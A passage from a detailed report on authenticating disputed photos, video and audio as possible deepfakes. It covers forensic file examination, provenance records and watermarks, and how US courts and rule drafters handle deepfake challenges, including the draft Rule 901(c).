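The safest wording describes the result and leaves the probability of a fake to the court. An examiner could write, "This result is about nine times more probable if the voicemail is synthetic than if it is genuine." It would be wrong to write that the voicemail is nine times more likely to be synthetic than genuine, because that assumes a 50% probability that it was synthetic before the test. The examiner's report should also name the detector and its version, describe the test recordings, say how many there were, and give a plausible range for the ratio.

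Some forensic laboratories translate ratios into words. On the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' scale, as Negroni and colleagues describe it, a ratio above a million is "extremely strong" support. No result in the tests above comes near that for a disputed file of unknown origin. Words without a ratio are harder to use. The Czech examiner's conclusions included phrases such as "synthesis or channel effect", which alert a court to a problem but don't indicate how strongly the evidence points to a clone.

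An examiner who reports a finding as "inconclusive" should say which of two things the word means. A validated detector may have given a result that is about equally common among fakes and genuine files, in which case the ratio is close to 1 and the examiner can report it. Or nobody may have validated the detector for that kind of recording, so there is no ratio to report. In the second case, *Same Speaker, Not Human* recommends leaving the recording's origin inconclusive if the laboratory cannot obtain representative test data. The examiner could write, "I could not determine whether this recording is synthetic, because no suitable tests exist for speech in this language over this kind of connection." The examiner should record the raw score in the working notes, where the other side's expert can examine it, and leave it out of the conclusion, where readers would treat it as the answer.

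Lawyers should not present an inconclusive result as a finding that the recording is genuine. Error rates also have to account for inconclusive results. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 files, classifies 60 correctly and five incorrectly, and reports 35 as inconclusive. It can claim 92% accuracy by ignoring the inconclusive results, although it classified only 60% of the files correctly. If a validated method returns "inconclusive" for 30% of fakes but only 10% of genuine files, that result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and is weak evidence of a fake.

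## File examination, provenance records and watermarks

An examiner who has no validated detector for a disputed recording can still examine the file. The way cameras, phones and editing programs work leaves traces in the file, and the examiner can check many of them without a neural network. Some cameras and generators also add a signed record of the file's history or a hidden watermark.

Examiners most often cite guidance from two bodies. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of mainly American practitioners, published *Best Practices for Image Authentication* in 2018. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued its *Best Practice Manual for Digital Image Authentication* in 2021. The ENFSI manual separates the data stored around a picture, such as its metadata, from the picture itself, and the table roughly follows that order.

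| Examination | What the examiner needs | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | The file as first received | Whether anyone has changed it since | An alteration before the first hash |
| Metadata and structure | The native file | Which device or program last wrote the file | An app that rewrote the file, or forged metadata |
| Compression history | A file nobody has resized | An earlier save, or a region with a different history | Resizing or strong recompression |
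| Sensor noise | A near-original file, and the camera or many of its pictures | Whether that camera took the picture | Resizing, strong compression, heavy processing inside the phone |
| Mains hum | Several minutes of sound and a log of the power grid | When someone made the recording, or where they cut it | A short clip, a telephone line, no log |
| Geometry | Clear shadows, mirrors or straight edges | A physically impossible scene | Too few features, or a forgery that leaves them alone |

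### Securing the file

Suppose the video of a man threatening his neighbour reached the neighbour's lawyer through a messaging app, which probably shrank and re-encoded it. The examiner should ask for the native file, the one the phone's camera software wrote, and copy it from the phone. If the phone is gone, a cloud backup may hold the same file.

Next, the examiner calculates a hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single pixel produces a very different code. Examiners should not rely on the older SHA-1 function alone, because researchers have constructed different files that share a SHA-1 hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to retire SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

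The chain of custody is the record of who held the file, when, and what they did with it. If the hash is the same at every handover, the court knows it has the same bytes that the first person hashed, but not what happened to the file before then. A deepfake that the police hash on the day they receive it will still match that hash at trial. Joseph Pochron, a digital investigator, told a 2025 symposium that the technology to help track the chain of custody for deepfakes was not yet ready, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

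### Metadata and file structure

Metadata is the information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the time, the phone model, the exposure settings and sometimes the location. Anyone can edit these fields with free software, so an examiner looks for contradictions. For example, the listed phone model may have no lens with the listed focal length, or the small preview image stored inside a photograph's file may still show the picture as it was before an edit.

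File structure is harder to forge. A video file consists of nested blocks of data, and each phone model or editing program tends to write them in its own order with its own default values. A file with the layout of a common editing program did not come straight from an iPhone, even if it is presented that way. In *Efficient Video Integrity Analysis Through Container Characteristics*, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a method based on these differences on 7,000 videos. It was 97.6% accurate in separating untouched videos from edited ones and identifying the editing software, even when the edit was a simple cut.

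That result depends on having the file as the phone or editing software wrote it. When a social network re-encodes an upload, it gives genuine and forged videos the same structure. The examiner can then show only that the file passed through that network. Missing metadata can also result from the upload rather than from forgery.

Some legal scholars doubt that these checks are enough. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed changes to the US evidence rules, cites articles from 2019 and 2021 which argue that witness testimony and metadata checks are likely to miss sophisticated fakes. Metadata alone is easy to fake. It is more useful alongside the phone's picture database, its backups and the recipient's account records, because a forger would have to make all of them agree.

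### Traces of earlier compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If a phone uses a step of 5 for one pattern, the possible strengths are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. If an editing program then saves the picture with a step of 3, these strengths move to the nearest multiples of 3, which are 0, 6, 9, 15 and 21. Strengths of 3, 12 and 18 almost never occur, although they would be common in a picture saved only once with that step.

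These gaps show that someone saved the picture at least twice. If the gaps appear everywhere except around the tear in a photographed parcel, the tear may have come from somewhere else. A second save proves little on its own, since rotating a photograph or sending it to a friend can cause one. Resizing the picture between saves breaks up the blocks and removes most of the pattern, so a photograph from a messaging app often gives no useful result.

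### Sensor noise and the claimed camera

No two camera sensors are exactly alike. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others, which leaves a very faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. To measure this pattern, an examiner collects many pictures from the same camera, subtracts a smoothed version of each picture from the original, and averages the noise that remains. The examiner then extracts the noise from the disputed picture in the same way and calculates how well it correlates with that average.

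In *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) tested sensor fingerprint matching on over a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras. The method matched about 97.6% of photographs to the right camera, and wrongly matched a photograph to another camera about 24 times in a million. A match therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 40,000, far higher than most detectors can support.

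The method is less reliable on newer phones, because they combine several exposures and process the result heavily. In *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2021) compared over 240,000 pairs of images from 54 recent smartphone models and found that separate phones of the same model could have correlated patterns. Many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei devices were strongly affected. An examiner who reports a match should therefore have tested other phones of the same model, and should not rely on the 2009 figure.

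Even a reliable sensor-noise match shows only that the camera took the picture. If a forger displays a deepfake on a good screen and photographs it, the photograph has that camera's sensor noise. A mismatch can be more informative. If a litigant says that an unedited, full-size photograph came from her phone, but it lacks the phone's noise pattern, the discrepancy needs explaining.

### Mains hum

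Mains electricity alternates at about 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, in the same way across the whole grid. Recorders near mains equipment often pick up the hum. An examiner can extract it, plot its frequency over time and look for the same curve in a log of the grid's frequency, such as the one London's Metropolitan Police began keeping in 2005. A match gives the time of the recording. A sudden jump in the hum can show where someone removed or inserted a passage.

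This method fails on short clips because, without further assumptions, an examiner can separate frequencies in a recording of T seconds only if they are at least about 1/T hertz apart. For a four-second voicemail that limit is 0.25 hertz, and the grid usually strays from its nominal frequency by less than that. Ten minutes of sound gives the examiner a long curve to match. A telephone line also removes the hum itself, which is well below the line's lower limit of 300 hertz, although fainter multiples of it may remain. Battery-powered recorders used outdoors may pick up no hum, so its absence is not suspicious. A careful forger could also add hum copied from the right date.

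### Shadows, reflections and perspective

In a photograph lit only by the sun, straight lines drawn from points on shadows through the points that cast them must all meet at one point, which may lie outside the picture, or, in some pictures, be parallel. The examiner draws several of these lines. If the lines for a man meet at one point and the line for the knife in his hand misses it by more than the measurement error, someone may have added the knife.

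In a photograph, lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should converge, and so should parallel edges, such as the two long sides of a table. Drawing these lines is important because people judge shadows and reflections poorly by eye.

Checking the geometry of shadows and reflections can work on a heavily compressed copy, because compression does not move them. The check fails on a picture of an overcast street or a plain wall, and a second lamp or a curved mirror can make a genuine scene look inconsistent. Consistent geometry is weak evidence of authenticity, because edits such as swapping a face or changing £180 to £780 leave the geometry of the scene unchanged.

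### Content Credentials

Content Credentials record a file's history as it happens, whereas the checks above reconstruct it from traces. Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*.

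When a phone that supports provenance records takes a photograph, its software writes a list of statements, such as when the photograph was taken and that a camera produced it. The software calculates a hash of the photograph and uses a private key, a secret number held in the device, to sign the statements and the hash together. If the owner then crops the photograph in an editor that supports these records, the editor adds a second signed record that describes the crop and refers to the first.

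Software checks a signed provenance record by recalculating the file's hash, comparing it with the signed one, and testing the signature with the matching public key. It also checks the certificate that identifies the key's holder. If someone changes a pixel after signing without making a new record, the hashes differ and the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the signed content has not changed since signing and that whoever controlled the key made the statements in the provenance record, but not that those statements are true. A phone may correctly record that it took a picture, even if the picture shows a deepfake on a screen. The signing device can also have a flaw. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that its Z6III camera, in multiple-exposure mode, could sign an image it had not taken. A court should ask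 who signed the file, at what stage, and whether the certificate was still valid.

### Watermarks in images and sound

Content Credentials are usually stored beside the picture, so copying only the picture loses them, whereas a watermark is in the pixels or sound itself. SynthID, Google DeepMind's system, uses one neural network to make tiny changes to an image and another to detect them. Developers of such systems train the two networks together and damage the images before they reach the second network, for example by compressing or cropping them, so that the first learns to make changes the second can still detect.

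Reading a watermark is a statistical test, much like counting green tokens in text. Suppose a scheme hides 48 binary digits in a picture. An unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by chance, and the probability that it matches 42 or more is about one in 20 million. If compression has damaged the mark and only 30 digits match, the result is weak evidence of a watermark, because an unmarked picture would match at least that many about one time in 18.

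SynthID marks audio by converting the waveform into a spectrogram, adding the watermark there and converting it back. Meta's AudioSeal, published in 2024, can show which parts of a recording carry its mark. That would help if somebody replaced a few words in a recording of a genuine call, provided that they used software that adds the mark.

A watermark shows that a particular company's system processed the content. Since early 2025, Google Photos has added SynthID to pictures edited with some of its generative tools, so the watermark can appear on a largely genuine photograph. Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by having a generator make a trivial change and presenting the watermarked result as the original. An earlier copy with a recorded hash would reveal the substitution.

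### Adoption and survival through ordinary handling

Both systems are now common, but coverage is patchy. Google said in November 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items, and it let users of its Gemini app check images for the mark. Its Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. Older phones, most surveillance cameras and many open generators do not sign their files. Someone who runs an open generator on their own computer can often switch off any watermark it has.

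A file can easily lose its signed history when people share it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's generator Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. A screenshot also lacks the credentials, because it is a new file.

Watermarks that withstand ordinary editing can still be removed by AI processing. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested RivaGAN, an older but robust watermark. Conventional methods removed it from at most 3% of images, while adding noise and having a generative model rebuild the picture removed it from 93% to 99%. Audio watermarks are also vulnerable. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine schemes, and none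 survived every distortion. SynthID's image watermark has a different design, so these results can't be used to estimate its survival rate.

The absence of a signature or watermark is almost no evidence either way, because a genuine video from an old phone has neither, and so does a deepfake from an open generator. Absence means more when there was good reason to expect one. If a litigant says that a file without credentials came directly from a Pixel 10's camera app, someone should explain how the credentials were lost.

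Farid, who helped build the models of politicians' mannerisms, has proposed that AI companies store a hash or fingerprint of every image they generate. A court could then ask each company whether a disputed image was one of its own (Pattison-Gordon, 2024, *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort*). This check would not depend on a mark in the file. An ordinary hash would fail after one recompression, so the companies would need fingerprints that tolerate small changes. Their records would still not include images from open generators.

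### The October 2026 panel

The US Judicial Conference's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, put deepfakes off for further study in May 2026, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). On 15 October it opened its meeting in Boston with a panel of experts, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*.

Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she does not believe there will be a scientific method to detect them. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal check, and that watermarks will improve but not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

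The tests on current generators largely support Norder, but Anderson's prediction goes further than the evidence. Two detectors still did fairly well on the LTX 2.3 clips that volunteers could not tell from genuine ones. The traces these detectors responded to may disappear, but nobody has shown that they must. Both speakers also have a stake in alternatives to detection. Brinsa points out that Anderson works with C2PA and that Norder has worked on Content Credentials and on watermarks for Meta's generated media. Brinsa still considers their warning honest.

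The panel also included Hany Farid of Dartmouth, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of NIST, an expert witness in digital forensics, and a specialist who supports federal public defenders in litigation. Press coverage focused on the companies' warning and gave the scientists' testimony far less attention. Their views are clearer from other sources. In July, Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). *Deepfakes in Court*, a law review article that Subrahmanian co-wrote, is less final than Anderson and predicts that generation and detection will remain "a cat-and-mouse game". Horan's agency took a similar position in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which reviews provenance records, watermarks and detectors and treats none of them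 as sufficient alone.

### Authenticating originals instead of detecting fakes

If fakes keep improving, establishing where genuine files came from may be better than looking for signs of forgery, because detectors have to keep up with every new generator, while an examiner authenticating a file only has to know how a particular phone writes its files, which changes more slowly. The examination can also reveal edits made without AI. There is precedent for this approach. Farid told Axios that when photographs and video were new, judges often required negatives or scrutinised timestamps.

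Companies that sell authentication software make this argument forcefully. Magnet Forensics' *The "deepfake detector" paradigm shift* calls detectors ineffective and recommends the company's own product, Magnet Verify, which analyses file structure and, the company says, gives a "clear, deterministic result". The page cites a study in which none of 16 detectors could consistently identify real-world deepfakes, but gives no error rate for Magnet Verify. A deterministic program returns the same answer each time it analyses the same file, but that answer can be wrong. Forensic Focus' *The Impact Of AI And Deepfakes On Digital Evidence Authentication* (2026) is an interview with a forensic examiner that covers the role of Amped Authenticate and was supplied by that software's maker. Much independent evidence supports the vendors' criticism of detectors, but their own tools need the same validation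 as detectors, on files that have passed through the same apps as the exhibit.

Many exhibits have no recorded origin. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police could not recover the recording device or establish the video's digital history, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). The woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defendant offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld its admission. A rule requiring a native file or a signature would have excluded the video, and the abuser would often be the person best able to destroy the original.

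Brinsa also warns that a file's history usually has an owner. A phone maker, platform or employer may hold the records a litigant needs, and a person with an old phone and no lawyer may be unable to get them.

File history also failed to stop a fabrication in a federal case in Texas. Brinsa reports that a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication was disclosed in open court at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it.

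## How US courts decide whether a challenged item is authentic

In *State v. Amyda*, the jury saw a video even though its recording device was unknown and it had no digital history. This is an ordinary result in the United States, where a proponent has to show fairly little before an exhibit goes to the jury, and no federal rule requires anyone to run a detector.

### The threshold in Rule 901(a)

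Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what its proponent claims. The judge does not decide whether the item is genuine. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains this standard of proof through *Huddleston v. United States*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. The judge asks only whether the jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. (Jesse Furman is a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee.)

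Suppose a judge listens to the threatening voicemail and thinks there is a 40% chance that the defendant left it. A former colleague of the defendant then testifies that she recognises his voice. A reasonable jury could believe her, so the judge should let the jury hear the voicemail despite those doubts.

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. A witness can testify that she saw the event in a video, or that she recognizes the voice in a recording. The proponent can also rely on distinctive details in the item and the circumstances around it, or show that the system that produced it, such as a shop's security cameras, gives accurate results. After the court admits the item, the opponent can still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

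Rule 902 lists items that need no witness to authenticate them, including newspapers and public records that carry a seal and a signature. In *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence*, Delfino points lawyers to two provisions on electronic evidence. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies that data copied from a device or file matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. Neither certificate establishes whether the events in a video took place.

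### Four cases

In *Amyda*, Iowa prosecutors authenticated a video of a sexual assault through the woman, who recognized details such as her bedroom and the defendant's tattoo. The defendant argued before and during the trial that the video might be a deepfake. The Iowa Court of Appeals found that he had pointed to no evidence of this and that nothing in the video suggested AI (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, May 2026 meeting papers). The original was missing, but Iowa allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and the court held that "bare conjecture" does not raise one. Neither that court nor the Iowa Supreme Court, which also upheld the video's admission, is reported to have relied on a deepfake detector.

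In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court found that a witness in a video was fake. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, had submitted several videos. In one, a witness with a blurred face spoke in a flat, disjointed voice, twitching and repeating the same expressions every few seconds. Kolakowski could compare this video with a genuine exhibit showing the same woman. The metadata also counted against the plaintiffs because it named an old iPhone model that lacked the features their explanation required.

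Judge Kolakowski watched the exhibits, read the file data and concluded, without a detector's score, that AI had produced the video. She dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it, but she refused that November. Her method worked because the fake was crude, and people find clips from current generators much harder to recognise.

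*Huang v. Tesla* arose from the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in 2018 while Autopilot was on. His family wanted to use recorded statements by Elon Musk about the system's safety, including a 2016 conference interview. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic, arguing that Musk, as a public figure, is often a target of deepfakes. In 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person disown their public statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the recorded statements. A deepfake detector would have added nothing, since Tesla had offered no sign that the recordings were altered and an audience had watched the interview live. The dispute concerned pretrial questioning, and the parties settled before a jury could hear the evidence.

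In *United States v. Reffitt*, the first trial over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, prosecutors played video of Guy Reffitt at the Capitol and recordings his son had secretly made of him at home. Reffitt's lawyer suggested, without evidence, that some of the material might be deepfaked. Here too, the reported evidence came from people who had been present, not from a detector. The son testified, as did police officers who had faced Reffitt on the Capitol steps and a man who had travelled to Washington with him. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts in March 2022.

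### Where judges disagree

Unsupported claims do not always fail, however. In February 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. It held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. Furniture and other details in the videos matched the real room, much as the bedroom did in *Amyda*. The majority gave this little weight, because most forgers start from real footage of real places and alter only what they need to. It also noted that a party who had had custody of the videos was technically skilled.

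The majority was right about how forgers work. A face swap keeps the original room, so a matching sofa is almost no evidence that the face is genuine. A tattoo on the defendant's hand is better evidence, though a forger with suitable photographs could copy that too. But the two dissents that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprints raise a real difficulty. Judge Singas asked what kind of expert a litigant would now need whenever the other side "cries 'deepfake'", with or without support. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could answer such an accusation if circumstantial evidence no longer counts. A parent who has one phone video and can't afford an expert might be unable to answer it.

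Other state courts have refused to go that far. Maryland's highest court held in *Mooney v. State* (2024), with deepfakes in mind, that the party offering an item need not rule out every possibility inconsistent with authenticity. A Colorado court held in 2019 that the mere possibility of faking a recording does not justify strict rules when nobody plausibly claims that the recording was faked.

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a casino after a scuffle with its guards claimed that someone had inserted speech he never uttered into the footage. His only support was his own belief and a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video, but the federal trial judge still needed considerable work from other people to resolve the claim. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department could not add material to its recordings, and a forensic analyst for the casino's side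 vouched for the files. The judge then watched the footage privately and rejected the claim. Because the man was seeking a penalty for evidence tampering, he had to prove that tampering was more likely than not, which is harder than resisting admission.

The defendant in *United States v. Martinez* said that wiretap recordings were fraudulent or made with AI, and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The court refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and he could present his theory to the jury. He had no evidence of fabrication, and the prosecution kept the equipment that might have provided some. In another case, a court in the Eastern District of Virginia found a witness's testimony enough to authenticate a video even though the opponent had raised a credible deepfake challenge, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report.

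### Claims that nothing can be trusted

A lawyer who cannot show that a particular video is fake may try to persuade jurors that any video could be fake. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. A federal appeals court agreed with the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case. Evidence that a screenshot conflicted with the phone's database would have made that connection.

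Rule 403 applies only to evidence, but judges have separate authority over what lawyers say in argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court set aside the judgment for the defendant. Mitchell adds in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the profession's model rules forbid lawyers to raise issues that have no basis in law and fact. A judge could remind lawyers of this, or issue a standing order that requires a pretrial hearing on authenticity and keeps baseless claims from the jury.

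Judges do not use these powers consistently. The defendant in *Amyda* told the jury, without supporting evidence, that the video was fake, and the appeals court treated that as a question of weight. The court in *Martinez* also left open the option of making such a claim to the jury.

### How often federal judges meet deepfake claims

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed every federal trial judge in January 2026 at the committee's request, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen of them (1.6%) reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Brinsa, who describes the Center's memo of 25 March, adds that most of the fifteen had seen it happen once.

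According to the minutes, 82% of judges who had never faced such a challenge said they would want some initial showing before considering it. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concluded that an unsupported objection will fail in most federal courtrooms. That is a reasonable reading, although the judges were predicting their own conduct. A narrow majority of the same group thought the rules should change.

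The survey cannot measure how many deepfakes reach court. It counted challenges, so it missed fakes that nobody questioned and included baseless objections to genuine recordings. More than half of the judges did not reply, and their experience may differ from that of the judges who did. The question, as Brinsa reports it, also left out messages and documents, which are among the easiest evidence to forge. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear nearly all family cases. A Virginia judge described such cases to Law.com as a hotbed for fabricated images.

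The informant's false material that led to the Texas indictment went much further than any of these challenges. Brinsa reports that the committee learned of it from a judge's survey response. The docket of the dismissed case gives no reason for the dismissal and contains no ruling on authenticity.

The material is not known to be AI-made, and a stricter authentication rule probably would not have prevented the indictment, because evidence rules other than those on privilege do not apply in grand jury proceedings. The case still shows that a serious fabrication can go unmentioned in a court record, so the small number of published rulings is poor evidence that fakes are rare.

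### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been working on deepfakes since 2023. Its draft Rule 901(c), as printed in Furman's report of May 2026, would create a separate procedure for one kind of dispute, in which the opponent says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item. The opponent would have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If the opponent did so, the judge would admit the item only if the proponent showed that it was more likely than not authentic. (The summary in the report gives this second burden to the opponent, which is a slip. The draft text and its explanatory note both give it to the proponent.)

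| | Who must show it | What they must show | How strong the showing must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a) today | Proponent | The item is authentic | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it |
| Draft Rule 901(c), first step | Opponent | Generative AI fabricated all or part of it | Enough for a reasonable person to find it |
| Draft Rule 901(c), second step | Proponent | The item is authentic | More likely than not, in the judge's own view |

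The second step would change the outcome for the voicemail that the judge thinks is 40% likely to be authentic. If the defendant had produced enough evidence of cloning, the judge would have to exclude the voicemail, even though a jury could reasonably believe the colleague who recognised the voice. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because such a witness may honestly believe a deepfake is real. The proponent would also need evidence such as the native file or the phone company's records.

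The draft also covers items that Rule 902 would otherwise admit without a witness. Unless the court ordered otherwise, the opponent would have to give reasonable notice before trial so that the other parties could respond. In May the members agreed that this notice need not be in writing. Brinsa reports that later wording makes clear that the procedure does not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. Even if an item passed the second step, the opponent could still challenge it before the jury.

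Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee as its reporter, told the May meeting that the change would reverse the results in *Matter of M.S.* and in the Virginia case. It would make no difference in *Amyda*, where the defendant would have failed at the first step.

A weakness of the draft is that it covers only generative AI. Other fakes are often not much easier to detect, contrary to what Capra told a member who asked about deepfakes made by other means. A digit changed on a receipt with ordinary software can be very hard to find, and so can a conversation staged with a second phone. The opponent also has to say which kind of tool the forger used, usually without having seen the original file. A litigant who can show that a video is probably fake, but not that AI made it, would get only the ordinary test. The committee hoped to hear from experts on whether the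 rule should extend to all AI, but even that would leave out forgeries made without AI.

### What could support a challenge

In a memo of 15 September 2026, Capra proposed listing in the note some facts that could support the opponent's first showing. Brinsa gives eight:

- metadata that is missing or odd
- timestamps that do not agree
- edits or compression traces that nobody has explained
- a copy offered without the native file
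- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation with the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The eight listed items do not include a detector's score. The items are examples, so an opponent could still offer a score, and a result from a detector validated on similar files would be better evidence than some of them. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and the surrounding facts.

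Judges would need to be careful with the first four, since simply sharing a file through an app can cause several of them. If those facts alone were enough, the opponent of almost any forwarded phone video could force the proponent to the second step. A contradiction between the recording and the phone company's records is much stronger evidence, because ordinary handling does not produce one. The proponent's use of AI tools is weak evidence unless those tools could have made the item.

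The list also favours the party who holds the records. In a case like *Martinez*, the government has the native files and the custody log. A defendant who cannot inspect them may be unable to make the first showing even if his claim is true. The draft does not give him access to them, so he would have to rely on the ordinary rules for obtaining evidence before trial.

### Arguments over a new rule

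The committee's draft is narrower than the proposal by Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman that started much of the debate. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), published by an association of court leaders, notes that their proposal would cover computer-generated and other electronic evidence in general. Its second step is also different. Once the opponent had made a showing of fabrication or alteration, the proponent would have to show that the item's value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. If a judge thought a shocking video was 55% likely to be genuine, the judge would admit it under the committee's draft, but could exclude it under the Grimm and Grossman proposal because of the harm it would do if it were fake. Their proposal gives more protection against a very damaging forgery, but it makes rulings harder to predict and could keep out a genuine video because it is shocking.

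Rebecca Delfino wants judges, instead of juries, to decide whether evidence is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, which reports on the debate in 2024, she said studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. Later tests of lay people support her claim. There is little reason to think judges are any better at spotting fakes, but they have the advantage of being able to hold a hearing, look at the file's history and give reasons. Delfino complained that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand", and in 2025 she submitted a revised version meant to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants.

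*Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) discusses both of these ideas and a third, requiring corroboration. This would fit the way fakes usually come to light, through evidence outside the recording, but it would be hard on a victim whose only evidence is the recording. Capra insisted that a contention such as "it might be a deepfake" has to be "a nonevent", and this became the first step of the draft.

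The Department of Justice opposes going ahead with the draft. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the May meeting that prosecutors and courts have handled photoshopped and edited evidence under the existing rules for years. She also predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because they are reluctant to make defendants reveal trial strategy. One member agreed that the draft was premature and added that people are deterred from offering deepfakes because doing so is a crime. She imagined a defendant surprising the prosecution at trial with a fake video of a cooperating witness. Capra replied that the draft would protect the government better than current law does, since the defendant would have to meet the higher standard once prosecutors had made their showing.

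The threat of prosecution did not stop the informant in Texas, and the *Mendones* plaintiffs presented their fake to a judge before anyone objected, but existing rules gave sensible results in most of the reported cases. The better argument for a new rule is that courts now disagree about what a party offering evidence must do when its opponent merely claims the evidence is fake. *Matter of M.S.* requires too much of that party, and the Virginia decision may require too little after a credible challenge. The draft rule would correct both problems but would not help against a convincing fake that the opponent cannot expose.

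### Status in December 2026

The draft has no legal force. In May the committee decided that too few courts had faced deepfakes to justify an amendment yet. It planned to perfect the text and hold it in reserve so that it could act quickly if needed. According to Brinsa, Furman said a one-year delay was reasonable if it helped get the rule right. On 20 October, five days after the Boston meeting, Brinsa still described the text as a working draft that the committee had not approved.

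Lawyers for Civil Justice, in its submission *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, had asked for that meeting to consider whether the rule was necessary and whether companies and litigants could work with it. The doubters seem to be gaining influence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project, which also includes a proposed Rule 707 on the output of AI systems. The article cites worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

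Even if the committee changed its mind, a new rule would take years to come into force. A proposed federal rule goes through public comment, several levels of judicial approval and the Supreme Court, and then waits for Congress. If the committee approved the draft in spring 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest on the usual timetable.

### State measures

States can act sooner. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025, in force since August of that year, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Lawyers can face sanctions if they offer an item they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated and don't disclose it.

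Under this approach, lawyers make the first check before an exhibit reaches the judge, and the check is not limited to generative AI. A lawyer who receives a screenshot from a client would do well to ask for the phone it came from. But the statute does not give judges a new test for a disputed item, and "reasonable diligence" can hardly mean running a detector that might miss most current fakes. The duty also applies only to lawyers, so it would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves.

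## When a detector's output is admissible in US courts

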